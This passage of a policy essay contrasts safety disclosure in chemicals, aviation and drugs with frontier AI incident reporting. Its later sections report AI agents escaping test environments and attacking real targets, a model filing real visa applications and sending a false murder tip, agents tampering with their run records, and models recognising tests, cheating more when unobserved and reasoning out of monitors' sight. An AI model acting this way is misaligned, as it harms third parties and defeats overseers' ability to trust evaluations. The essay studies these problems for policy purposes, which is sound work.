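The European sponsors let their American competitors see these results on condition of secrecy. In October 1972 the Americans pledged to hold the information "strictly in confidence" until the sponsors agreed to its release, according to internal documents that the broadcaster PBS later put online. The two groups met in Washington on 14 November. The representative of ICI, the British company that collected the signed agreements, would not discuss the research until everyone cleared the tables of notepaper.

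In January 1973 the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a federal research agency, formally asked for all information on the hazards of vinyl chloride. In a March letter, the association wrote of a "moral obligation not to withhold" important information from the government. But the minutes of a meeting on 21 May record this decision: "We should not volunteer reference to the European project". The companies would admit knowing about the project if NIOSH asked directly. Ten days later, someone at Union Carbide warned that if the companies kept the results from the government, the March letter could look like evidence of an illegal conspiracy.

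Industry representatives met NIOSH on 17 July. The meeting "materially lessened" the chances of hasty action by the agency, according to a Union Carbide memo written two days later.

The secrecy ended because workers at one company died. Goodrich told the government on 22 January 1974, and the public the next day, that workers at its plant in Louisville, Kentucky, had died of angiosarcoma, a very rare liver cancer that Maltoni had also found in his animals. The plant's doctor had identified four deaths, in 1968, 1971 and 1973.

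Fourteen months had passed since the Washington meeting. Disclosure in 1972 would probably not have saved the Louisville workers, because these cancers usually take years to develop, but it could have reduced other workers' exposure sooner. The government cut the exposure limit to 50 ppm that April and to 1 ppm a few months later. After NIOSH asked them to look for more cases, doctors reported 26 cases from six countries, 16 of them American (NIOSH's *Angiosarcoma of the Liver*).

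### How the companies used what they knew

The shared results changed some companies' conduct before the public heard of them. Vinyl chloride was also used at the time as a propellant in hair sprays and other aerosols. According to a Union Carbide memo of February 1973, compensation laws limited what a company would owe its own workers, but a company that sold the gas for aerosols had "essentially unlimited liability to the entire U.S. population". Aerosols were also a small market, and by July Dow had stopped selling vinyl chloride for them.

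The companies therefore acted fastest where they would lose few sales and could face large legal liability, much as Polinsky and Shavell's work on liability would suggest. They also acted quietly. At a meeting in January 1973, association members had worried that discouraging aerosol use too insistently might draw "undue and premature attention" to the risks for workers. Hairdressers who had breathed the gas for years learned nothing from Dow's withdrawal, though Dow did warn its own American vinyl workers of a "potential problem" that summer.

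Vinyl chloride also shows why competition may fail to make companies disclose a danger. Unravelling starts with companies that have good results to publish, but every manufacturer was selling the same gas, so none had a safer version to advertise. A company that revealed the danger would have hurt its own sales along with everyone else's. It would also have broken its agreement with the Europeans and perhaps lost access to later results.

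### The dispute over what happened

After the biologist John Edsall wrote that the association appeared to have deliberately deceived NIOSH, its representative, Albert Clark, replied in a July 1975 letter to *Science* that research sponsors often agreed to hold back preliminary data until a study was complete. He denied any intention to withhold bad results. Maltoni had shown some of his findings at a conference in Bologna in April 1973, and a US National Cancer Institute official who attended had also considered them preliminary. Clark added that the association itself had requested the July meeting with NIOSH, and that its delegation had told NIOSH about tumours at lower doses than Viola's.

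Edsall conceded some smaller errors, including one about a warning label. His main complaint was that the companies had not treated "extremely ominous" animal results as an emergency until workers began to die.

What the companies said at the July meeting is still in dispute. Rowe, who attended, later consulted his notes and said the companies had told NIOSH about tumours at 250 ppm. NIOSH's staff had no record or memory of this. Its director, Marcus Key, told a Senate subcommittee in August 1974 that nobody had mentioned liver cancer or named the new Italian investigator. If anyone had, he said, NIOSH would have taken "an entirely different course of action" (PBS's *Chemical Industry Continues to Try Hiding the Facts from the Public*).

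Clark's and Key's accounts could both be largely true, since the companies could have mentioned tumours without saying where they were or who had found them. The Bologna conference also weakens the claim that nobody in government knew. But Clark's letter did not mention the decision of 21 May, and that omission is hard to reconcile with an intention to tell NIOSH everything relevant.

The historians Gerald Markowitz and David Rosner told the story from company documents in their 2002 book, *Deceit and Denial*. Markowitz later became an expert witness for a former chemical worker who was suing Airco and other companies over his liver cancer. The companies hired another historian, Philip Scranton of Rutgers University, who wrote a 41-page critique of the book and its authors' ethics. The Nation's *Cancer, Chemicals and History* reports that the judge heard claims that Markowitz and Rosner's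 research was "not valid" and that they had "subverted" the publisher's review process.

Markowitz and Rosner answered that they would put Scranton's comments, their reply and the underlying documents online so that other scholars could judge (History News Network). *Reducing toxic risks*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, called their history "carefully documented". Both sides had a stake in the lawsuit, and Soffritti and colleagues take much of their chronology from the book, so their account is not independent confirmation. The dated pledge and the minutes are stronger evidence of deliberate delay. The companies' motives are less certain, and the two historians have disagreed about whether the companies expected the results to come out eventually.

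In 2001 the association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, said that the industry had "acted swiftly to make its workplace safe". This is a more accurate description of the industry's conduct after January 1974 than before it. Even after that date, the plastics industry went to court to stop the 1 ppm limit, having forecast costs of up to $90 billion and the loss of 2 million jobs. Soffritti and colleagues cite a later estimate that put the cost at $278 million.

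### Responsible Care and who joined it

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. People who did not live near a plant rarely distinguished one chemical company from another, so an accident at a careless company also hurt careful ones.

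The association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a pledge that every member had to adopt. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* describes the pledge's ten principles and six codes, which contain more than 100 management practices. One principle was to report chemical hazards promptly to officials, employees, customers and the public, which the vinyl chloride manufacturers had not done.

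The codes told companies which activities to organise but set no targets for the results. A member had to work on reducing its waste, for example, but could decide by how much. Each member assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the assessment, which nobody outside the company had to check. A member of the association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but had never done so by the time of King and Lenox's study.

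A pledge like this can appeal most to the companies with the worst records. Suppose an accident would cost a company 100 in fines and lost business, but only 80 if it could point to its membership as proof that it had followed accepted practice. Membership costs 1 a year. A careful company with a 1% chance of an accident each year would save an average of 0.2 a year, less than the fee, so it stays out. A careless one with a 10% chance would save an average of 2, so it joins. If outsiders can't tell which members keep the promise, the careless company gets this protection without becoming safer.

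Poor performers may also have better reasons to join. They have more to learn from other members and can still make cheap improvements. Large, well-known companies can gain too, because they lose the most when the whole industry has a bad name.

King and Lenox found evidence of both kinds of member. In 1990, companies were more likely to belong if they were large, well known or focused on chemicals, but also if they polluted more than similar-sized companies in the same business. Members might have appeared to pollute more only because they reported their emissions more accurately. The researchers found no sign that dirty companies were rushing to join in later years, or that clean ones were leaving.

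### Whether members became cleaner or safer

King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and industry. After 1990, members improved more slowly than non-members.

When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant. This second comparison depended on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers advised caution about saying that the pledge had made companies worse, but were more confident that it had not made them better.

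After 1990, the yearly rate of improvement rose by roughly 11 percentage points among companies that had not joined, and by only about 2 among members. King and Lenox suggest that the pledge may have led activists and officials to pay more attention to companies outside it. If so, members' promises changed their competitors' conduct more than their own. But federal rules on air pollution and other things also changed around 1990, and the study could not rule them out as explanations.

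In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to deal more directly with the problem that companies choose whether to join. They looked for influences on a company's decision that were unrelated to the plant they were studying. For example, if Dow faced pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey, it might find Responsible Care more worthwhile. Its plant in Louisiana would then become a member too, for reasons unrelated to conditions in Louisiana. They could estimate the effect of membership itself by comparing such plants with similar ones outside the programme.

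The method assumes that whatever Dow did in New Jersey did not also make the Louisiana plant cleaner. If it did, membership would tend to look better than it was. In the paper published in 2013, the researchers nevertheless found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%, while the average plant's was falling by 4% a year. In an earlier draft, which covered fewer plants, they had found no effect on average, and increases of 7% to 9% only in some versions of the analysis. The size of the increase is therefore uncertain, but neither the draft nor the published paper supports the idea that the pledge reduced pollution.

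The results for accidents were different. A companion study, *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69%. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, gave an estimate of only 0.66. Companies may have taken the safety codes more seriously because an explosion destroys their own property and makes the news, while routine emissions mostly harm other people.

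The association eventually required independent certification, which it announced in 2002 along with a new management system to replace the codes. It cited these changes when responding to King and Lenox's findings (Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). King later wrote that, according to a federal report, their research had a "direct role" in improving the programme (Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*). He has an interest in saying so, but an association that wanted public trust would plausibly react to published evidence that its pledge was not working.

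Certification became compulsory in 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members' emissions before and after that date with those of other chemical plants and found no discernible effect. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents either.

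| Study | Plants and years | Outcome | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| King and Lenox | 3,606, 1987–1996 | Pollution, early programme | Slower improvement, or no clear difference |
| Gamper-Rabindran and Finger | 3,278, 1988–2001 | Pollution, early programme | 15.9% more |
| Finger and Gamper-Rabindran | 2,963, 1988–2001 | Accidents, early programme | 0.66 to 2.99 fewer a year per 100 plants |
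| Vidovic and colleagues | 821, 1996–2010 | Pollution, after certification | None discernible |
| Li, Khanna and Vidovic | 1,136, 1996–2010 | Accidents, after certification | None significant |

One likely reason for the last two results is that the certifiers checked whether a company had a system for managing its risks, not how much its plants released. A company could pass with a well-documented system and unambitious goals. Certification may also have had a small benefit that these studies could not detect. The association reports that its members have had three record years in a row for employee safety (BIC Magazine's *Responsible Care companies deliver third consecutive year of record low employee safety*), but this trend alone cannot show whether they would have done as well without the programme.

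### Two programmes for releasing test results

Responsible Care mainly concerned how companies ran their plants. For many widely used chemicals, the public could not find the results of basic safety tests. The campaign group Environmental Defense (2001) pointed out that in the association's own study, fewer than 10% of the best-selling chemicals had even preliminary test results on the public record.

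In 1998 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched the High Production Volume Challenge, which invited companies to "sponsor" chemicals that the country made or imported in quantities of at least a million pounds a year. A sponsor collected existing studies on a standard list of hazards, such as poisoning, genetic damage and harm to reproduction or aquatic life. The sponsor then carried out any missing tests and published a summary.

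Competitors that made the same chemical could sponsor it together, which removed one reason not to test. Suppose three companies make a chemical, the tests cost 9, and each company would gain 4 from the results. No company will pay for the tests by itself, since it would lose 5 and its competitors would get the results free. If the three split the cost, each pays 3 and has a net gain of 1.

The companies also knew that the EPA might order tests of chemicals that nobody sponsored. They sponsored more than 2,000, so the programme made far more hazard information public than before. But the EPA didn't issue its first test order for the unsponsored chemicals until 2006, and that order covered only 17 of them.

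The programme had other gaps. Some results arrived late, and basic tests can miss harm that appears only after years of exposure, as vinyl chloride's did. Sponsors did not have to show how much of a chemical people were breathing or swallowing, or act on a bad result. And because a chemical had the same hazard whichever company made it, customers could not use the results to choose a safer supplier of it.

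The EPA had already tried to recover results that companies should have given it earlier. Since the 1970s, the Toxic Substances Control Act has required companies to tell the agency promptly if they learn that a chemical may present a substantial risk. In 1991 the EPA offered a compliance audit programme to companies that had failed to do so. Those that joined searched their files, handed over the studies they should have reported, and paid a set penalty for each one, up to a maximum per company.

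The cap on total penalties gave companies with the most unreported studies a reason to search for them thoroughly. Suppose the penalty is 6 per study, up to a total of 600. A company reaches the cap at 100 studies, and reporting more adds nothing to its penalty. If it leaves out the 101st study and the EPA finds it later, it could face an ordinary penalty, so it does better to report even doubtful cases.

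The programme brought in thousands of studies. The EPA's offer had succeeded, but the response was also evidence that the legal duty had worked badly until then. Many companies had evidently decided that their results did not count as evidence of a substantial risk, or that the agency would never find out.

The total number of studies is a poor measure of how many revealed serious dangers, since companies had a reason to submit trivial ones too. It also leaves out whatever non-participants kept in their files. Companies could ask the EPA to treat a chemical's identity as a trade secret, so outsiders could read a report of harm without knowing which substance it concerned. Unlike NASA's reporting system for pilots, the programme reduced the punishment for late reports without removing it, and it was a one-time offer rather than a permanent way to report new hazards.

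### The Toxics Release Inventory and the 33/50 programme

Congress also reacted to Bhopal, passing a law in 1986 that created the Toxics Release Inventory, a public record of the toxic chemicals that each plant releases. The law did not require plants to release less. In the period that King and Lenox studied, a plant had to report every year if it had at least ten full-time employees and made or processed 25,000 pounds of a listed chemical, or used more than 10,000 pounds.

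King and Lenox calculated that the chemical industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over their study period. Publicity probably contributed. Lenox told the Duke Chronicle that the industry had become cleaner mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production, and the inventory gave the public something to press companies about. But it is difficult to say how much of the fall the inventory caused, because there were no comparable figures from before 1987 and the rules applied to nearly all large plants at once, leaving no obvious comparison group of similar plants that were not covered.

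The figures are also not always comparable across years or plants. The EPA has changed the list of chemicals over time, so the studies of Responsible Care used only those that plants had reported consistently. Plants must also report how their production changed from the previous year, and they interpret the question differently. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that a plant whose output fell by 20% might enter 0.8, 8 or 80.

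Even so, the inventory let researchers test the industry's claims about itself. Members of Responsible Care submitted self-assessments to the association, but King and Lenox could look up what each plant had released. They warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries.

In 1991 the EPA used the inventory to set voluntary targets. Under its 33/50 programme, companies promised to help cut releases of 17 priority chemicals by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. The EPA measured both cuts from 1988, so reductions made before the programme began counted towards the targets even though the programme could not have caused them.

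Releases could have fallen most of the way to the target without any promises. A steady decline of 8% a year from 1988, for instance, would have left them 44% lower by 1995. To find the programme's effect, researchers therefore have to compare participants with similar companies that did not take part, and allow for year-to-year changes that affected all companies.

Researchers who have tried this disagree. *Voluntary Pollution Reductions* (Innes and Sam, 2008) describes a 1999 study that credited the programme with significant reductions. It also describes a 2007 study in which Vidovic and Khanna argued that the effect disappeared once they accounted for changes over time. If Vidovic and Khanna are right, the participants mostly promised cuts they would have made anyway.

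## Which conditions of the older industries frontier AI lacks

Disclosure worked better in the older industries when other conditions supported it. Pilots reported mistakes to NASA because it could not punish them, and drug companies registered trials because journals would otherwise refuse their papers. Frontier AI lacks most of these conditions. Some are missing only because nobody has built the necessary institution, and others are missing because of how the technology works.

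| Condition | Aviation | Drugs | Chemicals | Frontier AI | Why AI falls short |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard reports don't help rivals or attackers | Mostly | Partly | Mostly | Partly | Its nature, for reports of dangerous abilities |
| Shared definition of an incident and a count of exposure | Mostly | In trials | Partly | No | No institution |
| Standard tests | Yes | Partly | For basic hazards | Few | Both |
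| Neutral body that receives reports | NASA | Regulator only | Regulator only | New, voluntary channels | No settled institution |
| Legal protection for those who report | Yes | Little | Partial, once | Little | No institution |
| Gatekeeper who can refuse market access | Yes | Yes | Weak | Not in the United States | Mostly no institution |
| Products stay the same after testing | Mostly | Yes | Yes | No | Its nature |
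| Competitors lose together when one fails | Often | Seldom | Often | Sometimes | Both |

Researchers disagree about how closely AI rules should follow those of older industries. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes some who think controls from safety-critical industries would fit AI with minor changes. Others find that aviation's hazard analysis methods work for machine learning only if developers also keep monitoring a model after release. Kierans and colleagues would match each legal tool to the kind of harm it handles best. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares AI with aviation, drugs and finance, and concludes that none of them is a complete template.

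### What a report gives away

When a pilot reports a confusing runway sign, rival airlines learn nothing that would win them customers. The results of a failed drug trial help competitors, who can abandon similar drugs, but they don't help anyone cause harm. A report that an AI model can break into well-defended software may help both rivals and attackers.

No institution can fully remove this problem when the hazard is a model's ability. Even under the plan by Kolt and colleagues, which keeps training details from competitors, participating developers would learn about dangerous abilities in hacking and biology.

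Accounts of failed safety measures are more like the pilot's report. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes what the UK AI Security Institute changed after agents acted against real people during one of its tests. The institute tightened control of internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them. Other testers can copy these measures, and attackers gain little from reading about them. A reporting body could therefore share accounts of failures widely and restrict findings about what models can do to governments and the defenders who need them.

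### Counting incidents

Official definitions of an AI incident conflict. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that the European Union and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, count only harm that has happened. California also counts some cases where a model's deception only raises the risk of harm, and New York has adopted California's wording. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, accepts events that nearly caused harm.

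According to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, American federal guidance from October 2026 defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls. An event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company, but not if an attacker's instructions were the main cause. The guidance defines near misses separately.

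Differences in reporting rules determine which incidents the authorities learn about. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, California officials said that the attack on Hugging Face fell below the state's reporting threshold, although OpenAI did notify the European authorities. The attack would almost certainly meet the federal definition, because the agents broke out of their test environment, but the federal guidance is voluntary.

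Even with one definition, people could count incidents differently. In another case that Hoefer describes, an Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications, in May and August. That could count as one incident or 20, and Sidhu and colleagues list how to count repeated failures as an unsettled question.

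Interpreting a count of incidents also requires a count of exposure, which airlines have in flights and drug trials have in patients. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs it examined last summer, or 8.2%. Anthropic found three incidents in 141,006 runs, about 2 per 100,000. AISI's rate is almost 4,000 times as high, but AISI counted runs of a single hacking challenge in which agents were meant to have internet access, while Anthropic counted incidents across all the tests in which Claude could have reached the internet. Readers can therefore learn almost nothing from these rates about which tester was more careful.

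Chen, Chhun and colleagues point out in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) that nobody can measure risk from an incident database without knowing how widely people use a system and what share of incidents they report. Suppose agents work 1 million hours in one year and there are 200 incidents, of which people report 40. The next year, agents work 4 million hours and there are again 200 incidents, but people report 80. Reports have doubled, even though the rate of incidents per hour has fallen by three quarters.

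Chen and colleagues use self-driving cars to show that better incident figures are possible for AI. Manufacturers of these cars must report incidents, and researchers can divide the number of incidents by the distance travelled. Frontier developers already measure usage to charge for it, so frontier AI lacks this condition only because nobody requires them to publish comparable figures. A regulator would need separate totals for different kinds of work, since an hour of summarising emails carries less risk than an hour with hacking tools.

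### Standard tests and changing products

The EPA could give chemical companies one list of basic hazards to test for, because a test for genetic damage stays useful for decades. AI tests go out of date when models begin to score near the maximum or when the questions leak into training data. Developers therefore can't rely on a permanent set of questions, but they could still agree on procedures, such as how many attempts a model gets, which tools it has and whether testers turn off its safeguards.

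Aviation offers a precedent for standardising procedure. Kierans and colleagues cite DO-178C, an aircraft software standard that requires companies to document their work so that auditors can trace it throughout the software's life. They argue that such requirements helped innovation by making liability more predictable.

Outside testers can apply one procedure to many models, but only if they have access. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that when a developer refuses to let AISI test a model before release, nobody has to tell Parliament or the public. A duty to publish refusals would take little effort to meet and would give customers a reason to be suspicious of a missing result, as in Dye's model.

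No agency could make AI models as stable as drugs. A pill sold next year is chemically the same as the pill in the trial, but developers update their models and customers connect them to new tools. Even an unchanged model can behave very differently with new instructions and software, as OpenAI found when it used ChatGPT's to repeat the test behind the Hugging Face attack. A test result therefore applies to a model together with its instructions and tools, and a system card can be out of date within weeks. Developers could identify the exact version they tested and repeat the tests after large changes, though this would make every update more expensive.

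### Who receives reports

Kolt and colleagues want the government bodies that receive reports to protect confidential information, understand the technology, have the power to respond and be independent. NASA's aviation safety reporting system shows that a single body does not need all four qualities, since NASA collects the reports while the power to act stays with the FAA.

The United States began building something similar for AI in October 2026. According to Hoefer, the White House's AI task force said developers must immediately disclose incidents, and it put Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, in charge of designing the process. A day later, three federal agencies published the voluntary guidance and opened channels for reporting incidents and near misses. They were the standards institute NIST, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA).

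NIST, which writes technical standards and does not punish companies, most resembles NASA. The NSA protects American computer systems but also breaks into foreign ones, so it might value a report about a model's hacking ability for reasons other than safety. Developers may be less candid if they don't know which purpose their reports will serve.

Other proposals would add investigators. GovAI recommends independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses, including those that occur during training, testing and internal use. *Beyond Training* reports a similar proposal by Chatzipanagiotis, who wants the European Union to create independent investigation authorities and separate reporting from liability, as aviation does. In November, American lawmakers from both parties introduced a bill for a cyber and AI review board, according to *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review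 board* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Such a board could play a role similar to the NTSB's in aviation. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* finds that Britain lacks even an effective system for reporting AI incidents.

A neutral body would still make mistakes. AISI had no product to sell, but its agents attacked real targets, and it had to fix the same sort of weak controls as the companies did.

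### Protection for reporting

Hoefer explains that a developer might not want to write a candid report because the details that help others prevent a similar incident, such as what engineers knew and when, also help a plaintiff or prosecutor. GovAI therefore proposes piloting safe harbours for companies that report early and honestly. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cited NASA's confidential system as an example of how to encourage reporting.

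Legislators could supply this protection, but they would have to adapt NASA's version, which protects individual pilots. Pilots have a strong reason to be careful because they are on the plane, whereas a company protected from liability might take more risks with other people's safety. An AI version could keep NASA's exception for crimes and accidents by protecting reports of near misses but leaving companies liable when a model has injured someone or broken into someone's systems.

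Kierans and colleagues suggest limiting the liability of developers that obtain a federal safety certificate. They base this on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps what the American nuclear industry must pay after an accident. They acknowledge that a cap limits compensation without limiting the damage, so the certificate's safety requirements would have to be strict enough to justify the cap.

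Liability can also spread good practice. Kierans and colleagues describe a 1932 American case over a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugboats had none, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care because a receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo. By the same reasoning, if one AI developer published a cheap safeguard that worked, a court could ask why its competitors had not adopted it. Broad immunity would weaken that pressure.

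### Permission to sell

A drug company that withholds a trial from the FDA may lose the right to sell its drug. No American authority has to approve a frontier model before release, so a developer can release one with thin test results. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups asked the Senate for binding standards and compulsory independent audits (ARI, 2026). OpenAI has backed a measure that would require outside reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Compulsory review would make it harder to hide a bad result, but the reviewer would be a gatekeeper like the FDA only if it could also block the release.

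Congress could create a gatekeeper, but one that acted only at release would miss much of the danger. The break-ins of summer 2026 happened during tests, and some involved models that were not for sale. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators working inside companies could examine models meant only for internal use, which pre-release tests may never cover. A gatekeeper with the same access could require companies to get its approval before giving such models powerful tools.

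A gatekeeper also depends on honest information. The FAA could have refused to certify the 737 MAX, but Boeing had misled it about the plane's software.

### Shared losses

The Bhopal disaster gave even careful chemical companies a reason to want their competitors to be safer. Drug companies have less reason to care, since a rival's failed drug can leave them with more customers. AI developers are somewhere in between. They can gain customers who lose trust in a rival's model, but a serious accident at one company could bring restrictions on all of them. The groups that wrote to the Senate after the summer's incidents already blamed "leading AI companies" as a group.

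Governments could make developers share more of the losses, for instance by requiring every developer to pay into a fund after an accident at any one of them. Each would then have a financial reason to warn the others. But vinyl chloride manufacturers also faced shared losses, and they used their shared knowledge to protect the product they all sold. Shared losses encourage companies to be honest with the public only if outsiders are likely to find out anyway.

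### Models that recognise tests

An AI model may behave better when it recognises a test, whereas a pill works the same way inside and outside a trial. If the model does behave better, the published results will make it look safer than it is in ordinary use.

AISI has studied how often models raise the possibility, unprompted, that they are being tested. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had models act as research assistants in an AI company and gave them chances to sabotage safety research. The researchers confirmed no instances of sabotage. When the models reasoned in writing, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 36.3% of cases, and a preview version of Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%. In a later AISI test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

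These figures come from different tests, so they do not establish a trend, and a model may recognize a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites AISI's results for Claude Opus 4.6. The model correctly identified tests 80% of the time, compared with 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%.

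Chinese developers also face the problem of models recognising safety tests. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that within a few months Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to doing so nearly as often as American models.

A model's recognition that it is being tested matters most if it changes what the model does. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a November experiment in which models were given a task that tempted them to cheat, with or without a sentence saying it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 7% of runs with the sentence and 34% without it. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the rates were 53% and 57%. The comparison used a single artificial task, and peralice called the work very tentative.

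Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the runs it classifies as likely tests and in 10% of other runs. If it classifies 20% of the developer's test runs as likely tests, the developer will report an overall misbehaviour rate of 8.2%. If the next version classifies 96% of them that way, the reported rate will fall to about 1.4%, even if the model behaves no better in ordinary use. Competitors might then copy a training method that had only made the model better at detecting tests.

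More realistic tests can help. Souly and colleagues imitated the software their own staff used for coding. On ordinary tasks, even the best model could tell the imitation from real use only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models recognized the sabotage tests more easily, partly because the tasks were unusual. Souly and colleagues note that a model might be just as likely to suspect a test if it met such a task in real use, in which case the test would still be a fair guide to its behavior.

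Developers could also publish, with each result, how often the model suspected it was being tested. Outsiders would need the model's full written reasoning to check this, and AISI had it for Anthropic's models but not for GPT-5. Even full access to the reasoning may not be enough for long, because Apollo Research (2026), which tests AI models, expects more capable models to be better at hiding that they have recognised a test.

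### Models that nobody can recall

Merck could take Vioxx off the market, but a developer that lets people download a model's weights cannot delete their copies, even if it later publishes a safer version. A public report of how to defeat the model's safeguards will therefore help attackers for as long as anyone keeps a copy.

Open-weight models are close behind the leaders. AISI found that on hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro perform about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. A developer that warns about a closed model's hacking ability may therefore give defenders only about half a year before anyone can download a model with similar skill.

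People who run open models on their own machines also keep the records of what those models do. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, criticise the focus on frontier developers and call for independent reporting that also covers open models and the agents people build with AI. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June that publicly available models running on local machines could power a worm (a program that copies itself from device to device) that changed its strategy as it spread. If a criminal released such a worm, the model's developer would have no log of what it did.

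Better institutions can reduce this danger only before the weights are public, by requiring tests or a gradual release. Developers of open models therefore have more reason than others to let outsiders test a model and to publish the results before releasing it.

### Why AI might be easier

AI also has advantages that the older industries lacked. Only a few companies train the most capable models, so METR could examine four developers' strongest internal models for one joint report. By comparison, aviation's ASIAS system has hundreds of participants.

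Having only a few frontier AI developers makes agreement easier but anonymity harder. ASIAS can hide one airline among dozens, but readers could often guess which of four or five AI developers had an incident, even if the report didn't name it. A small group can also keep a secret more easily, as the vinyl chloride companies did.

Developers can keep far better records than airlines or hospitals. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), by Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, points out that developers can collect comprehensive data about incidents on their own systems, while public databases depend on the news and volunteers. Anthropic searched old test runs and found break-ins that nobody at the company had noticed at the time, whereas a chemical company that took no samples in 1960 cannot go back and measure what its workers breathed.

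But someone has to look at the records. Hoefer reports that Anthropic did not discover the false murder tip its model had sent in July until late September, and the Philadelphia police criticised the delay. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

The records may also become less revealing. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing out its working, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for earlier models. 凤凰网 also reports that OpenAI's agents had tried to tamper with records of their own runs. GovAI wants the law to specify what data developers must keep. Such rules could protect the records, but they can't preserve reasoning that a model never writes down. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026)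 concludes that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

AI's clearest advantage over the older industries is speed. OpenAI fixed the flaws that government testers found in ChatGPT Agent in a day. AISI paused its most dangerous tests after its August report and was ready to resume most of its testing by 1 October. In aviation, the helicopter route near Reagan airport was removed 12 years after the first proposal to change it.

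These quick repairs mostly changed the software and procedures around a model. Correcting what a model has learned can require more training and new tests. A repair also reaches only the copies that the developer controls, so a fast repair helps most with closed models and least with models that anyone can download.
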